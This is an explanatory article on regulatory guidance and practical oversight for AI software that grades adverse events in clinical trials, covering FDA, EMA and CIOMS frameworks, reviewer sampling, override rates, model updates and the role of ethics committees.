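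The framework begins with three steps, shown here for a dose-escalation trial.

1. Define the question. For example, did this participant have a dose-limiting toxicity in the first cycle of treatment?
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other information people use with it. For example, the model searches each day's clinic notes and proposes a grade, which the investigator compares with the full record.
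3. Assess the risk, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer, relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do.

The risk rises with either part. The ratings below are an application of the framework to grading, and the FDA did not assign them.

| What the grade is for | Software suggests a grade and the investigator decides | Software files the grade |
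|---|---|---|
| Mild headaches in the final safety table | Lower influence, low consequence | High influence, low consequence |
| Dose-limiting toxicity | Lower influence, high consequence | High influence, high consequence |

Having a person decide the grade reduces the model's influence but not the consequence of a wrong grade. A suggested grade for a possible dose-limiting toxicity therefore still needs much stronger supporting evidence than one for a headache.

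The software's influence is also easy to underestimate. If the investigator accepts every suggestion, the software in effect makes the decision, even if the documented process treats each suggestion as one piece of evidence among several. A sponsor that wants to claim low influence should therefore measure how often its reviewers correct wrong suggestions, because a signature does not show that anyone checked.

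The draft's clinical example concerns monitoring for a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials of a hypothetical drug, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home and be monitored as outpatients. The draft rates both influence and consequence as high, because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and a participant sent home could have the reaction without treatment at hand.

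This example is about predicting a reaction, whereas grading software describes one that has already happened. A doctor can check a grade against the notes on the same day, but nobody can check a prediction until it is too late to change the monitoring. The comparison is closest for software that files grades and triggers a dose decision without review, because there too a single model output determines how a participant is treated.

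In the remaining steps, the sponsor plans tests that match the risk, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. If it is not, one option is to add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. For example, software that failed as an automatic grader could suggest grades instead of assigning them. The sponsor would then have to test it again with the people who will use it.

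### What CIOMS recommends

The CIOMS working group included people from regulators, drug companies and universities. *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (Durand, 2025), a presentation by an EMA staff member, describes the group's scope as the collection, analysis and communication of individual safety reports from any source. The group's advice therefore applies directly to a sponsor's safety department, which handles reports from trials, but only by analogy to the hospital investigator who grades a participant's event before any report exists.

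CIOMS describes three forms of human oversight, which it takes from the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI.

| Form | Definition | Example in grading |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person can intervene in every decision | The investigator confirms or changes each proposed grade |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person takes part in the design and monitors the system as it runs | Software files grades, and staff check a sample every week |
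| Human-in-command | A person oversees the whole activity and decides whether and when to use the system | The sponsor allows software to grade laboratory results but not symptoms |

CIOMS warns that sources draw the boundaries between these forms differently. Its own summary describes human-on-the-loop as a system whose results a person checks, which readers could mistake for review of every grade. A protocol that specifies "human oversight" should therefore state how many grades a person checks, and whether they check them before anyone acts on them.

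The report's general rule is that some human oversight is always necessary. If a process has no person in or on the loop, the organisation should justify this with a risk assessment and take measures to reduce the risk. A step such as looking up a potassium threshold can therefore be automatic, as long as someone remains responsible for the decision to automate it. But a lack of time to review the grades would not be an adequate justification, because it does not address the consequences of a wrong grade.

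CIOMS suggests that organisations begin with a high proportion of human review, then reduce it if the system meets targets they set in advance. After any change to the system, the checks should concentrate on what changed. If a supplier replaces the model used in a trial, for instance, staff would return to checking more grades, starting with the kinds of event the new model was meant to grade better.

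If software has classified some serious events as non-serious, one possible response is for people to review every event it marked non-serious until they understand and fix the problem. The CIOMS report gives this as an example, not a requirement, but it makes statistical sense because a small random check can easily miss rare errors. Suppose software has marked 460 events as non-serious and five of them are serious. A random check of 50 would find none of the five 56% of the time. Checking all 460 would take about 38 hours at five minutes each, which is a reasonable amount of time if one of the five is an unreported, life-threatening reaction.

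CIOMS proposes keeping reviewers alert through training exercises with simulated data or inserted false positives. Exercises for severity grading should also include events that the software missed or graded too low.

### The EMA's more flexible approach

The EMA's 2024 reflection paper seems more permissive than the CIOMS report. It says drug-safety monitoring may allow "a more flexible approach" to AI, and it mentions severity scoring of adverse event reports as one use. The CIOMS report lists clinical trial cases among its examples of high-risk contexts, along with new substances and public health emergencies.

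Much of the difference comes from the setting. The EMA's passage is about medicines already on the market, where a company may receive many thousands of reports about a drug whose main harms doctors already know. A trial may have only a dozen participants and test a drug whose harms are still unknown, and one severity grade can determine the next participant's dose.

The EMA uses "flexible" only for models that continue to learn from new data after a company starts to use them. The company remains responsible for checking their output, validating the models, monitoring their performance and documenting the results. In the same paper, the EMA does not accept continued learning in late-stage trials that support a drug's approval, and expects a fixed model instead. A fixed model removes one source of drift in severity grades.

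The EMA and CIOMS guidance still differ somewhat for a safety department that handles reports from both trials and marketed drugs. The EMA's passage does not distinguish trial reports from other adverse event reports, so a company could read it as permission to use one continuously learning model for all of them. CIOMS would treat the trial reports as riskier. A company can satisfy both by letting the model learn from reports on marketed drugs and using a fixed copy, with more human review, for trial reports.

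The EMA paper also has two categories that help sort the uses of a severity grade. In CIOMS's summary, "high patient risk" covers systems that affect patient safety, and "high regulatory impact" covers those that substantially affect a regulator's decision. Software that flags colitis so that a doctor can delay a dose belongs in the first category. Software that grades events after a large trial has ended poses little risk to its participants, but could belong in the second if its grades determine how safe the drug looks.

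In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. Like the earlier papers, they recommend a clear context of use and checks that match the risk. The most useful addition for grading is that performance tests should cover the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. To meet this principle, a sponsor would need more than an F1 score from old notes; it would also need to know how accurate the grades are after its own investigators have reviewed them. The principles are not binding and set no minimum accuracy.

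### Medical device law and the EU AI Act

Grading software may also be a medical device. In the EU, software generally qualifies as one if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring disease in individual patients. A program that compiles grades for a statistician is unlikely to qualify, but one that proposes grades so that doctors can decide on the next dose is much closer to the definition, even if its maker describes it as a research tool.

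US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, if it makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them. A system that shows the relevant passages beside a suggested grade fits this exclusion better than one that files a grade without explanation. But the exclusion may not cover software used mainly by research coordinators, as in the Boston crossover study, because many coordinators are not health professionals.

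How the EU AI Act applies to a system that grades adverse events depends largely on whether the system is a medical device. Grading adverse events is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but an AI system is also high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. EU device rules generally require this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The maker of a high-risk system must use suitable test data, keep logs and design the system for human oversight. CIOMS advises organisations to assess each system separately and take legal advice where necessary.

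The EU AI Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. This could cover a program that a university builds for one trial, but probably not one that a hospital also uses in ordinary care. The Act's high-risk rules for AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Either way, they do not apply to a trial that uses such software in 2026, although the medical device rules already do.

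### The FDA's pilot on early-phase trials

In 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot programme to evaluate how AI could improve early-phase trials. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that companies and academics asked the agency to clarify the pilot's objectives and set specific metrics and goals. The proposal does not change who must report an adverse event, or when. For severity grading, a useful metric would be the share of dose-limiting toxicities that the software misses and the investigator then catches. No published study has yet measured this in a dose-escalation trial.

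## How an investigator should check an automated grade

Suppose the software processes the notes of the woman with colitis the morning after her admission, before her colonoscopy. The notes mention five extra stools a day and hospital care, so the software proposes "diarrhea, grade 3". The correct entry will turn out to be colitis, grade 2. The investigator has to care for her before anyone knows that, and correct the record afterwards.

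The last column of this table shows whether each step is based on studies of adverse event grading, evidence from other fields, regulations, or reasoning alone.

| Step | For this participant | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the participant safe | Check for dehydration and a perforated bowel; hold the next dose | A wrong grade can wait, but a perforation can't | Reasoning |
| 2. Open the source record | Read the full notes and the colonoscopy report; ask her about anything missing | A highlighted passage can be genuine and still not support the grade | Grading studies |
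| 3. If the stakes are high, grade before seeing the software's grade | Write down "colitis, grade 2" | People tend to follow a suggestion | Other fields, with mixed results |
| 4. Compare with the written criteria | Check colitis in the CTCAE version that the protocol specifies | Specific criteria make grades more consistent | Grading studies |
| 5. Judge seriousness and cause separately | Serious, because of the admission; "probable", because of the tests | Neither follows from the grade | Regulations |
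| 6. Record agreement or override, with reasons | "Changed to colitis, grade 2, after colonoscopy" | Others can check the decision later | Other fields |
| 7. Report | Send the event to the sponsor | The sponsor can't see the patient | Regulations |

In step 2, the investigator has to read the whole note. An investigator who only checked that the highlighted words were present could accept most of the false flags that Bejan and colleagues examined, because those notes mentioned the event but did not attribute it to immunotherapy.

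The investigator often should not wait for the other steps before reporting an event, even though reporting is last in the table. Her hospital admission already made the event serious, so the investigator can send a first report that day and supply the final name and grade later.

### Grading before seeing the software's grade

Most of the evidence for step 3 comes from diagnosis. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI tool's answers from the start, and eight recorded their own answers first. When the tool flagged a finding, those who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%, so the tool may have less influence on radiologists'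 judgments of urgent findings.

Radiologists were not clearly more accurate when they answered before seeing the tool's answer. On findings where radiologists usually agree, seeing the tool's answer from the start raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the tool was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the tool was wrong. By these rather imprecise figures, seeing the answer from the start helps overall if the tool is right more than two-thirds of the time.

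*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 70 physicians did better on written diagnostic cases when they saw an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI, a version of GPT-4, went first and 82% when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so physicians usually did well to follow it. Investigators have less to gain from following grading software, because it is often wrong about the exact grade.

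A better argument for grading first is that it produces two independent opinions. When they differ, someone should look again, and the differences over several months show how the software performs on current patients. Knowing the first opinion can easily influence the second. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites a study in which second readers of mammograms who knew the first reader's opinion were more likely to recall a woman if the first reader had done so.

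Independent opinions help only if people act on the differences. The radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues changed only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the tool's. The physicians in the other trial were more willing to change their minds. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Their system listed the points of disagreement, and they had to choose whether to revise or keep their answers. A grading screen could do the same, and a second clinician could decide whenever one grade is below 3 and the other is 3 or higher.

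The software should not receive the investigator's grade either. Everett and colleagues noticed signs that the physicians' answers influenced GPT-4 when it received them with the case, although it was told to analyse the case independently. If the note already contains the investigator's grade, a matching grade from the software is not an independent second opinion.

A severe flag also reveals to the investigator that the software assigned at least grade 3, which is part of the answer. One solution is to send the urgent alert to the treating doctor and have a colleague grade the event from a queue that also contains unflagged records. A site with only one doctor can hide the exact grade and the name of the event from that doctor, but not that the software flagged it as severe.

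In the Boston crossover study, reviewers took about three minutes longer per note without the software. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, reports that in several studies of chest scans, radiologists read faster but performed minimally worse when they saw the AI's results from the start. It therefore makes sense to reserve blind grading for possible dose-limiting toxicities and events that could end a participant's treatment.

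### Acting before anyone confirms a flag

A severe flag should be enough to justify a reversible protective step, such as delaying a dose for a day, repeating a blood test or waiting to enrol the next participant at a higher dose. A person should decide whether to lower a grade, close a case or take a protective step that is hard to reverse or carries its own risks, such as stopping the drug permanently or starting high-dose steroids. This rule rests only on the reasoning that a needless one-day delay is usually minor, while a wrongly closed case may never be reviewed again.

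Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how many flags are false. Suppose a trial has 1,000 adverse events, 50 of them truly grade 3 or higher, and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%.

| | Flagged as severe | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly severe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not severe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flags, 95 are false and only 45 are correct. Delaying a dose after a flag is worthwhile if dosing someone with an unrecognised severe event would do more than about twice as much harm (95/45) as a needless delay. That is likely for an infusion given every three weeks, but less certain for a daily drug against a fast-growing cancer.

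Critics could object that 95 false alarms would delay treatment for people who need it and teach investigators to ignore the flags. Doctors already ignore many prescribing alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes two large medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and miss the ones that could prevent harm. A one-day delay could also become a lost treatment cycle if nobody reviews the flag.

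Most flags would not delay a dose. If participants have an infusion every 21 days, flags arise evenly over that period, and someone checks each flag within a day, about one flag in 21 would hold up an infusion, or about five of the 95 false flags. The real number would probably be higher because doctors write many notes on infusion days, but on those days a doctor is with the participant and can check the flag immediately.

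The concern that flags will be ignored is a good reason to limit automatic dose delays to events that could kill or cause lasting harm within days, such as myocarditis. Each delay also needs a deadline, after which an unread flag goes to another clinician. A site that can't staff this should not let flags delay doses.

A delay for review should not itself affect the grade. Some protocols count any event that forces a change of dose as a dose-limiting toxicity, so staff should record the reason for the delay as "awaiting review" until someone confirms the event.

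The rule also needs an exception for faults that affect many results. If a unit error gives 300 normal potassium results a grade of 4, one person can confirm the fault, check a sample of the results and approve correcting all 300.

### Why checking only the flags is not enough

If the investigator checks only the 140 flags and corrects every mistake among them, the trial will record 45 severe events instead of 50. This removes the overgrading but leaves all the undergrading, which makes the drug look safer than it is.

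Checking a random 10% of the unflagged events gives the investigator only about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five missed events. Each missed event has a 90% chance of being outside the sample, so the chance that all five are outside it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the investigator would have to check about 45% of the unflagged events, or nearly 390.

Finding no missed events in a sample is also only weak reassurance. If 28 severe events were hidden among the 860, a check of 86 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. In that case, the software would have found only 45 of 73 severe events, or 62%.

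The assumed 90% is optimistic. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a review, reports that the GPT-4o version of irAE-GPT had a sensitivity between 0.74 and 0.88 and a specificity between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the hospital or trial data. Those figures are for detection, and grading is harder. Software with the lowest sensitivity and specificity in those ranges would miss 13 of the 50 severe events and wrongly flag about 142 others.

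Investigators can find more of the missed events by checking records that contain other signs of a severe event.

| Sign in the record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | Colitis that worsened after the clinic note | Severe fatigue at home; admissions elsewhere |
| Trial drug stopped or delayed | An event that the doctor acted on but described only briefly | Events that nobody recognised |
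| Abnormal laboratory value | Liver or kidney damage without symptoms | Pain, numbness and other symptoms with normal blood tests |
| Participant's own report | Fatigue, pain or anxiety missing from the notes | Harm without symptoms; people who don't answer |

Suppose 100 of the 860 unflagged events have at least one of these signs, and these 100 include four of the five missed severe events. An investigator who checked all 100 would find four, while one who checked 86 of the 860 at random would find an average of 0.5. The random check is still necessary because only it can find an event with none of the expected signs. It also provides an unbiased estimate of how many such events remain.

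Another option is to run a second system in parallel, which CIOMS suggests as a way to monitor the main one. If the second system also has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its errors are independent, it would flag four or five of the five missed events, along with about 86 events that are not severe. But if both systems make errors on the same vague notes, the second might find only one of the five and still add about 86 false flags.

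*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* found a similar limit for human readers, who can correct an AI's errors only if they do not make the same ones. A second system should therefore work differently from the first. A program that combines laboratory rules with admission records would probably be more useful than another language model that reads the same notes.

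### Three ways to use reviewers' time

An investigator could review every event, focus on the riskiest ones, or review only those the software grades with low confidence. The table applies each approach to the same 1,000 events, at four minutes per event, roughly the median for assisted reviewers in the Boston crossover study. Risk-based sampling covers all 140 flagged events, the 100 unflagged events with other signs of severity, and 10% of the remaining 760. The last row assumes that 80 events have low-confidence grades, including two of the five missed severe events and 40 of the 95 false flags.

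| Approach | Events reviewed | Reviewer time | True severe events recorded | False severe grades left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every event | 1,000 | 67 hours | 50 | 0 |
| Risk-based sampling | 316 | 21 hours | 49 | 0 |
| Review uncertain events only | 80 | 5 hours | 47 | 55 |

These totals could be much higher in practice. If each event took the ten minutes that assisted reviewers reported spending per patient in the skin study by Lu and colleagues, reviewing all 1,000 events would take 167 hours.

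Reviewing every event doesn't require anyone to know in advance where the software fails, which matters most for a new drug with unfamiliar harms. It is also practical in a small trial. If 30 participants have 15 events each, reviewing all 450 takes about 30 hours over the whole trial. But the table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, and reviewing every event depends on that assumption more than the other approaches do. Only one in 172 unflagged events is a severe one that the software missed, and people often overlook targets that rare.

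Risk-based sampling finds almost as many severe events in a third of the time. Reviewers may also be more alert, because one in 25 of the unflagged events with other signs of severity is a missed severe event. But investigators choose these signs from experience with earlier drugs, so a new kind of harm may not produce any of them.

Reviewing only uncertain events takes by far the least effort, and it works well if the software is uncertain when it is wrong, as in the pathology study described earlier. But a language model can give the same wrong grade three times in a row, and no one would then review the event.

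Investigators in a dose-escalation trial should review every event, since one wrong grade can change the next dose. Those in a large randomised trial could also start by reviewing every event, then move to risk-based sampling once they have measured the software's errors at their own sites. Reviewing only events with uncertain grades is suitable when the events are mild and do not affect any treatment decision. These recommendations rest on arithmetic and reasoning, because grading studies have not compared the three approaches.

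### Override rates and planted errors

The override rate is a useful warning sign if the investigator knows roughly what rate to expect. In the 1,000-event example, 95 of the 140 severe flags are false, so a careful reviewer should lower about 68% of the severe flags. A reviewer who lowers only 10% is accepting most of the false flags, while one who lowers 95% is rejecting 133 flags, at least 38 of which are correct.

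Trial staff should calculate separate override rates for severe flags, for grades that reviewers raise, for grades they lower, and for each reviewer. A single rate for all grades is much less informative, as the Boston system's 2% illustrates.

Someone also has to check whether the overrides were right. In prescribing, an override means dismissing an alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and that 29% to 100% of the overrides were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts from the 62 clinicians who overrode them most often. About 68% of those overrides were appropriate, but others exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. A sponsor could likewise ask a second clinician to review a sample of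 lowered grades and the written reasons for them.

Planted errors test reviewers more directly. A colleague takes finished cases with known grades, changes some of the software's grades and adds the cases to the reviewer's queue. Most of the changes should make severe events look milder, because reviewers most need to catch those mistakes. The planted cases should be rare, or reviewers will be more alert during the test than in ordinary work. They must never reach the live safety database, where a false grade could delay someone's treatment.

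A few planted errors can reveal very poor checking but can't measure performance precisely. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 68% to 99%. At four minutes each, 20 planted cases take a reviewer 80 minutes. The evidence for the method comes from other fields, where researchers have used planted errors to measure how often people accept wrong advice. It is still uncertain whether regular tests keep reviewers alert between tests.

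### After a model update

In their field guide, Gallifant and colleagues propose rerunning all the reference notes whenever the supplier releases a new model. They would also send 5% of current notes to the new model without using its answers. They would accept the new model if its main measures stay within three percentage points of the old model's and human reviewers find no increase in invented or unsafe content. The team has not yet evaluated these proposals.

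A three-point tolerance is too fine for a small test of severity grades. If the reference notes include only 20 severe events, one extra miss lowers sensitivity by five points. A trial could instead run the new model on all its past notes and have a person review every event that only one of the two models, old or new, placed at grade 3 or higher. Running the model on 10,000 notes would cost about $200 at the Boston system's rate of about $2 per 100 notes, not counting the reviewer's time.

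If the supplier withdraws the old model between the second and third dose groups, the sponsor can regrade the first two groups with the new one to help keep all three comparable. A person should confirm any reduction in grade before it takes effect. Reviewers should then check a larger share of new events until the new model's error rate is clear.

Performance can also change without an official update. The field guide proposes that people check 20 notes a day and investigate if F1 falls by 5% or disagreement with human reviewers rises by ten percentage points. This would detect a general failure quickly, but not a problem limited to severe events. If one note in 20 describes a severe event, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% would add only about one miss every three days to the daily check, so the trial needs the targeted checks as well.

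### When to suspend the tool and regrade past cases

The investigator and sponsor should agree in advance on what would make them suspend the software. Reasonable triggers include:

- the software misses a life-threatening event and nobody can explain why
- a fault affects many participants, such as an outdated threshold or a missing baseline
- the supplier changes the model without notice
- reviewers catch fewer planted errors than the trial's minimum

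CIOMS recommends withdrawing a system if fixing it seems ineffective or too costly, and having a plan to continue the work without it. Trial staff must therefore still be able to find and grade events by hand, which takes regular practice.

Suspending a faulty program can also remove protection, because it may still find some severe events that staff would miss. Under the asymmetric rule, the investigator could review every event by hand and ignore the program's low grades, but keep receiving its severe flags as prompts to look at a participant. If false flags are the problem, it is better to turn the flags off too.

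The next task is to regrade past events, starting from the last date the software passed a full check. Suppose it passed on 20 February, the supplier changed the model on 1 March, and staff noticed a missed event on 10 April. If staff know the change caused the fault, they can start from 1 March. Otherwise they should start from 20 February, since the fault may have begun before the change.

Staff first recheck grades for participants who are still taking the drug, because a corrected grade can still protect them. They then recheck events that affected a dose decision, since a missed dose-limiting toxicity may mean that current participants are taking too much of the drug. Other events can follow. If the fault may have hidden events altogether, staff also have to search the original notes, because the hidden events will not be in the list of recorded events.

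The people who regrade should not see the old grades or, if possible, the treatment assignments. They should review all the affected events, including those that look correct. If they reviewed only suspiciously low grades, they would correct the undergrading and leave the overgrading, and the drug would look more harmful than it is. The trial should keep both the old and new grades, with the date and reason for each change. If regrading reveals an unreported serious event, the investigator should report it to the sponsor immediately, without waiting for the rest of the review.

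## What ethics committees and data monitoring committees should review

The ethics committee at the hospital treating the woman with colitis receives a report of her event because it was serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug. The data monitoring committee sees it later as one of perhaps 40 serious events in her treatment group. Neither committee reads her medical notes, so each has to look for software errors in another way.

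The ethics committee can judge the software and the plan for using it before anyone enrols. The data monitoring committee compares totals between treatment groups, so it can notice patterns that a software error might produce. According to *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, this committee is often the only group that sees unblinded safety results (results by treatment) during a trial.

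### Which events reach an ethics committee

Two sets of US rules apply to ethics committees, which US law calls institutional review boards. Part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds, and part 56 of title 21 covers trials that the FDA regulates. Many drug trials fall under both. Each requires prompt reports to the board of "unanticipated problems" that involve risks to participants or others. In its 2007 guidance, HHS defines such a problem by three tests:

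- It is unexpected in nature, severity or frequency, given the protocol and the people in the trial.
- It is related, or possibly related, to taking part in the research.
- It suggests that the research puts people at greater risk of harm than anyone had recognised.

A severity grade can decide whether an event counts as unexpected, which is the first test. In one example from the guidance, a psoriasis drug was known to cause mild rises in liver enzymes, and the fifth participant in a trial then developed liver failure. The event is an unanticipated problem because it was much more severe than expected. If software had graded it as a mild liver injury and nobody had corrected it, the event would have looked like a known side effect and the board might not have heard of it.

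Most adverse events fail at least one of the tests, and the board does not need individual reports of them. US agencies emphasised this because boards were receiving too many reports. FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting to IRBs* (2009) describes complaints, some made at a public hearing in 2005, that large numbers of reports without context were making it harder for boards to protect participants. Many of the reports described single events at other hospitals, which a board could seldom interpret without the rates in each treatment group. The FDA made an exception for events that are rare but often caused by a drug when they occur, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction, because even one unexpected case is informative.

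The FDA withdrew the 2009 guidance when it published its current guidance for investigators and sponsors in December 2025. According to NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB*, investigators must now send the board every IND safety report, which is a sponsor's urgent warning to the FDA and investigators of a possible serious risk. The number of these reports stays manageable mainly because the sponsor has already screened them.

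Grading software could again increase the number of reports that boards receive. Suppose a sponsor sends 50 safety reports a year to each of 40 hospital boards, for a total of 2,000 copies. If the software's wrong labels lead to 30 unnecessary reports, the boards receive another 1,200 copies. A board can reduce this risk by approving the software only if a person confirms each event before the sponsor reports it. It can also ask for regular totals, such as the number of severe events and the share of grades that reviewers changed, instead of individual flags. The sponsor should still report any event that meets the three tests to the board individually, even if software found it first.

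In the European Union, national law determines whether an ethics committee helps assess sponsors' urgent safety reports. Under the Clinical Trials Regulation, the sponsor must also notify the countries involved, within 15 days, about any other unexpected event that changes the trial's balance of benefit and risk.

### Whether the software needs ethics review

The best-known checklist for this kind of review is the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), which the MRCT Center, a research-policy centre in Boston, wrote with WCG, a company that runs ethics boards. The framework distinguishes AI that is the treatment under study, or directly influences it, from AI that helps administer research, for example by transcribing interviews. Administrative uses may fall outside an ethics board's remit.

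Grading software could belong in either category. A grade that delays a participant's next dose directly influences her treatment, and the framework lists adverse event detection among the uses of AI in trials that need close scrutiny. A grade that appears only in the final safety table seems more administrative. The category matters because the framework's checklist for administrative AI has no question about missed events, while the main part includes one about false negative rates.

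Boards have good reason to review both uses. Under the HHS rules, a board can approve a study only if its plan adequately provides, where appropriate, for monitoring the data to keep participants safe. Software that finds or grades adverse events is part of that monitoring. More specific advice may follow, since the MRCT Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Clinical Research* project page describes a task force that began work on administrative uses in February 2026.

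### Questions to ask before approval

When it launched the framework, the MRCT Center (2025) said that boards were already seeing protocols that involved AI, and that missing details often delayed their review. Public trial records have similar gaps. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) had two people and six language models classify 15 registered trials. The records often made it hard to tell who oversaw the AI, or whether people formed their own judgement before they saw its output. A committee therefore has to ask for these details. The answers below are invented.

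| Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the software decide? | "It proposes a grade from each clinic note. An investigator confirms the grade before it affects a dose." | "AI supports our safety monitoring." |
| Who was in the validation study? | "Patients on similar drugs at two of our hospitals, including some whose notes are in Spanish." | "The developer tested it on thousands of records." |
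| How many severe events does it miss? | "It missed 6 of 80, and our reviewers caught 4 of those." | "It is 95% accurate." |
| Who can override it? | "Any investigator can raise or lower a grade. The on-call doctor reads severe flags at weekends." | "There is a human in the loop." |
| What happens after an update? | "We use a fixed version, retest before any change and tell you if it misses more than 10% of severe events." | "The supplier keeps it up to date." |
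| Where do the records go? | "They stay on the hospital's servers, and the supplier can't train on them." | "The data are anonymised." |
| What will you tell participants? | "What the software reads, who checks it and that it can miss symptoms." | "The consent form has a general clause on data." |

The third question is probably the most useful, because a committee can use the answer to estimate how many severe events the software would miss in the trial. If the software missed 6 of 80 severe events, its true miss rate could be from 3% to 16% (95% confidence interval). In a trial that expects 50 severe events, it would miss about four, possibly as many as eight. The committee can then ask how the investigators plan to find those events. It cannot make this estimate from an overall accuracy figure such as 95%, which can be high even when the software misses severe events.

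The MRCT Center suggests asking whether anyone could link the data back to a person. Saying that the data are anonymised is not enough, because a clinic note can identify someone without naming her, for example through a rare cancer, an employer and the date of an accident. The Center also warns that data used to train a model cannot be removed from it later. The committee should therefore allow training only if the consent form explains that participants who withdraw from the trial cannot withdraw their notes from the model.

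Updates are harder to handle because US boards must generally approve changes to a study before they take effect, and a committee that meets monthly can't examine every new version of a language model. The MRCT Center recommends agreeing in advance on what would trigger a new review or a return to an earlier version. A protocol could allow updates that pass a specified test, and require a new review if the software misses severe events more often or takes on a new role. Without such an agreement, a sponsor might install updates without telling anyone, or keep using a faulty version while it waits for approval.

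The MRCT Center and *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review*, an article in the trade publication CenterWatch, both suggest that committees without the relevant expertise can consult someone who has it. For grading software, a statistician and a doctor who treats similar patients may be more useful than an AI engineer, because most of these questions are about error rates and their consequences.

### Whether to tell participants

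CenterWatch's article advises boards to make sure the consent form covers any AI used to make treatment decisions. This advice would clearly apply to software whose grades change doses without review. It is less clear whether the advice applies to software that only suggests a grade to the investigator.

The argument for telling participants in both cases is that a reasonable person might want to know that software reads their medical notes and influences decisions about their treatment. Even a suggested grade can influence those decisions, because people tend to follow suggestions. Participants may also care where their notes go, whatever the software does with them.

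The argument against telling participants about the software is that consent forms are already long, and every added paragraph makes the main risks easier to overlook. Hospitals don't usually describe the software that processes blood tests or checks prescriptions. Participants might also wrongly conclude that no doctor reads their notes. The MRCT Center leaves the question open, asking whether it may sometimes be appropriate not to inform participants, for example when a fixed algorithm is part of a device and the research does not modify it.

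A short statement like this one meets most of these objections: "A computer program reads your clinic notes to look for side effects, and a doctor checks what it finds. It can miss things, so please tell us about any new symptom." The second sentence could make the trial safer by encouraging participants to report symptoms that a note might leave out. A longer explanation is justified if notes leave the hospital, if the supplier will train on them, or if a grade can change treatment before a doctor has checked it. A committee could reasonably accept no statement if the program uses fixed rules to compare laboratory results with CTCAE thresholds on the hospital's own computers.

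### When the software makes an error

Suppose the software grades a participant's severe colitis as grade 2, and she receives another full dose before anyone notices. She recovers without further harm. The investigator must decide whether the error is an unanticipated problem, a protocol deviation, both or neither.

The closest official example to a software error is in the HHS guidance, where a pharmacy technician's mistake gives a participant ten times the planned dose and she suffers no detectable harm. The mistake is still an unanticipated problem because it was unexpected, was related to the research and put her at greater risk. By the same reasoning, a software error can be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

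Some software errors are expected. If the approved protocol lists a miss rate of about 8% for severe events, a single miss is expected in nature and frequency, but a miss rate of 20% would be unexpected. A sponsor could exploit this by stating a high miss rate in the protocol, so that almost any number of errors would be "expected". The committee can prevent this by refusing to approve a rate it considers unsafe.

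A software error is a protocol deviation only if someone did not follow the protocol. The classifications below apply the HHS tests to invented cases.

| What happened | Protocol deviation? | Unanticipated problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses one severe event, within the stated miss rate, and the investigator finds it the next day | No | Probably not |
| The investigator signs a grade without reading the note, as the protocol requires, and the participant gets a full dose that she should not have had | Yes | Probably |
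| An update doubles the miss rate, although staff tested it as the protocol requires | No | Yes |
| The sponsor installs an update without the required test, and a later check finds no wrong grades | Yes | Probably not |

Calling every error a deviation would hide the third case, which could affect the most participants. Some investigators may prefer this approach because a deviation can seem like paperwork. Reporting every wrong grade as an unanticipated problem would again give the board too many reports. A sensible compromise is to report faults that affect many participants, and any single error that exposed someone to a serious risk the protocol had not described, and to give the board a yearly count of the rest.

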